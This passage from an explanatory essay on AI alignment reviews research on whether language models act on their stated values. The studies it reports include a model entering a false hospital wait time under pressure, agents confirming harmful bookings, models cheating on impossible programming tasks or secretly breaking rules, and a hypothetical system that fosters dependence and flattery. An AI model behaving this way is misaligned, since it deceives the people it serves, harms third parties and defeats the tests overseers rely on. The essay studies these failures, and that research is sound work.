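Step 5,000 came early in the model's training, after it had read about 10 billion tokens, roughly half of one per cent of the total. But a baby would take several hundred years to hear that much language at the million words a month that Cusack and colleagues estimate.

A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, and the study did not test what the same copies could do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the early date. It found that models acquire their moral distinctions while learning to predict text, and that later training adjusts these distinctions but does not create them.

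Judging and acting are hard to separate in a model that cannot yet follow instructions. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) measures what such a model has learned by checking whether it gives the better of two responses a higher probability. That probability is also the chance that the model will write the response, so a model that passes the test is already more likely to write the better response than the worse one, even if it will almost never write either.

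### The dispute over which carries over further

Millidge set out to refute a view held by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their pessimism about AI. Soares expects that some AI system will eventually become good at fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, and that its apparently good values will then no longer hold. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

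The main analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and hunger and sexual desire evolved because they helped people do so. When people later became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of trying to have as many descendants as possible. Their abilities had carried over to a new environment without the "goal" of natural selection.

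Yudkowsky's explanation is that someone with a false belief makes wrong predictions and can discover the error, whereas a goal that differs from what the trainers wanted need not cause any failure. Soares adds that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, but these lessons don't determine what goals the thinking serves.

Two hypothetical flaws show why a trained system may be able to correct its skills more easily than its values. In the first, the system has learned to start the answer to any logarithm problem with a 2. When it designs a bridge, its calculations will be inconsistent, and it can trace the error and fix it. In the second, training has taught the system to be kind but also to make people dependent on it. This doesn't cause any calculation to fail, and if the system examines its desires, it will use those same desires to decide which to keep.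 Faulty training can also teach useful skills by accident, since a badly designed game still gives practice in planning, but faulty lessons about kindness may teach only flattery.

Those who side with Millidge reply that people can have preferences about things they don't know how to do. Someone who has no idea how to engineer a plague can still be firmly against it. An AI system that has learned what people want could therefore apply that knowledge to inventions nobody has thought of yet, and ask when it is unsure.

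Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are addressing different questions. Millidge's evidence is about whether a system understands human values, and Soares already grants that it may. Soares wrote that correct answers to moral questions are "not much evidence either way", because a system can learn to give them as it learns any other answers. The pessimists doubt that those values will motivate the system and continue to do so as it acquires new ideas and options. People who supervise the system at each step can correct it when its options change, so whether the values continue to motivate it may also depend on how long it works unsupervised.

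Soares admits that the prediction is hard to test before it is too late. But researchers can already test the narrower question of whether current models act on the values they can state.

### Stating a value and acting on it

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares judging with acting in 248 short scenarios. In one, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. If she reports less than 30, the hospital gets a bonus that will save three jobs, including hers. When asked what Dana should do, the model OLMo-3 consistently chose the honest figure. When put in Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

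In about one in five of the scenarios that qualified for the comparison, OLMo-3 took an action it had judged wrong. It did so less often when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure, so the change from "Dana" to "you" does not explain the whole gap. But the test favoured judgment in one way, because the model could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter at once. When it could think about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its judgments.

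The later stages of training seem to determine whether a model has a gap between judging and acting. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI each took the same model, which had learned by predicting text, and trained it further. In the test, only Meta's version acted against its own judgments more than chance could explain. So what a model learns about values by predicting text does not by itself determine how it will act.

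Poor judgment is also part of the problem for agents that operate a computer. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that were one click away from confirming a harmful booking, and in one version first asked the agent whether it should go ahead. When the fact that made the booking harmful was on the site record in front of the agent, it answered that it should stop in 29–45% of cases, and harmful bookings fell by 17–27 percentage points. When the agent had read the fact in an email several screens earlier, it answered that it should stop in only 2–14% of cases. The same models often recognised the harm when they saw all the pages together, so an agent can pass a test of judgment and still fail to make that judgment when it is about to act.

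Improving a model's judgments may not be enough to change its actions. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) altered the internal activity of models to change whether they judged an action unsafe. This had a strong effect on their judgments but a much weaker one on which action they preferred. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that, in dialogue, models departed from their stated values even after reasoning explicitly about them.

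People don't always act on their judgments either, as the children who kept their stickers showed. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that ten language models and 55 people reported in a questionnaire with the values behind their choices in realistic dilemmas. The correlation was 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people.

### Training on stories and training on conduct

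If understanding good conduct were enough to produce it, training a model on descriptions of well-behaved AI should improve its behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this with three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. The first was trained on 230,000 documents, including invented news articles and film plots, in which AI systems chose to behave well. The second was trained on the same number of documents in which they behaved badly, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same training in reasoning, maths and programming, but no safety training.

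On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the version trained on documents about good AI and the version trained on documents about bad AI behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the version trained on documents about bad AI did better. When the versions worked as agents, with chances to cheat on impossible programming tasks or secretly break rules, their average scores did not differ reliably.

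The documents therefore changed which answer the models picked on a familiar kind of question but not how they acted in an unfamiliar situation, as Soares would predict. But OpenAI tested only one set of documents at one point in training, and it suggests that more varied documents, or introducing them earlier in training, might work better.

Rewarding good conduct directly worked much better in a second OpenAI project from 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The model earned rewards for meeting each conversation's criteria for a good response. A comparison model had the same amount of training without these conversations.

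The model with the new training did better on 44 of 53 tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. To see how far the effect carried over, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model only on conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1, though it still cheated a lot.

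The most informative comparison used the same conversations with different rewards. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests when it was rewarded for the chosen traits, but on none when it was rewarded for general helpfulness instead. Meeting difficult moral situations in training was not enough without rewards that favoured good conduct in them.

This result favours Millidge because using judgments about good conduct in one field as rewards improved conduct in others. It also fits the pessimists' point that good conduct needs its own training and does not follow from knowing what people value. The two OpenAI projects used different models, data and tests, so the contrast between reading and rewards is suggestive but does not come from a controlled comparison.

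Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the good behaviour by training the model to give bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated ways. Its score on a general test of misbehaviour fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had had no reinforcement learning. The smaller drop may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the rewards for good conduct.
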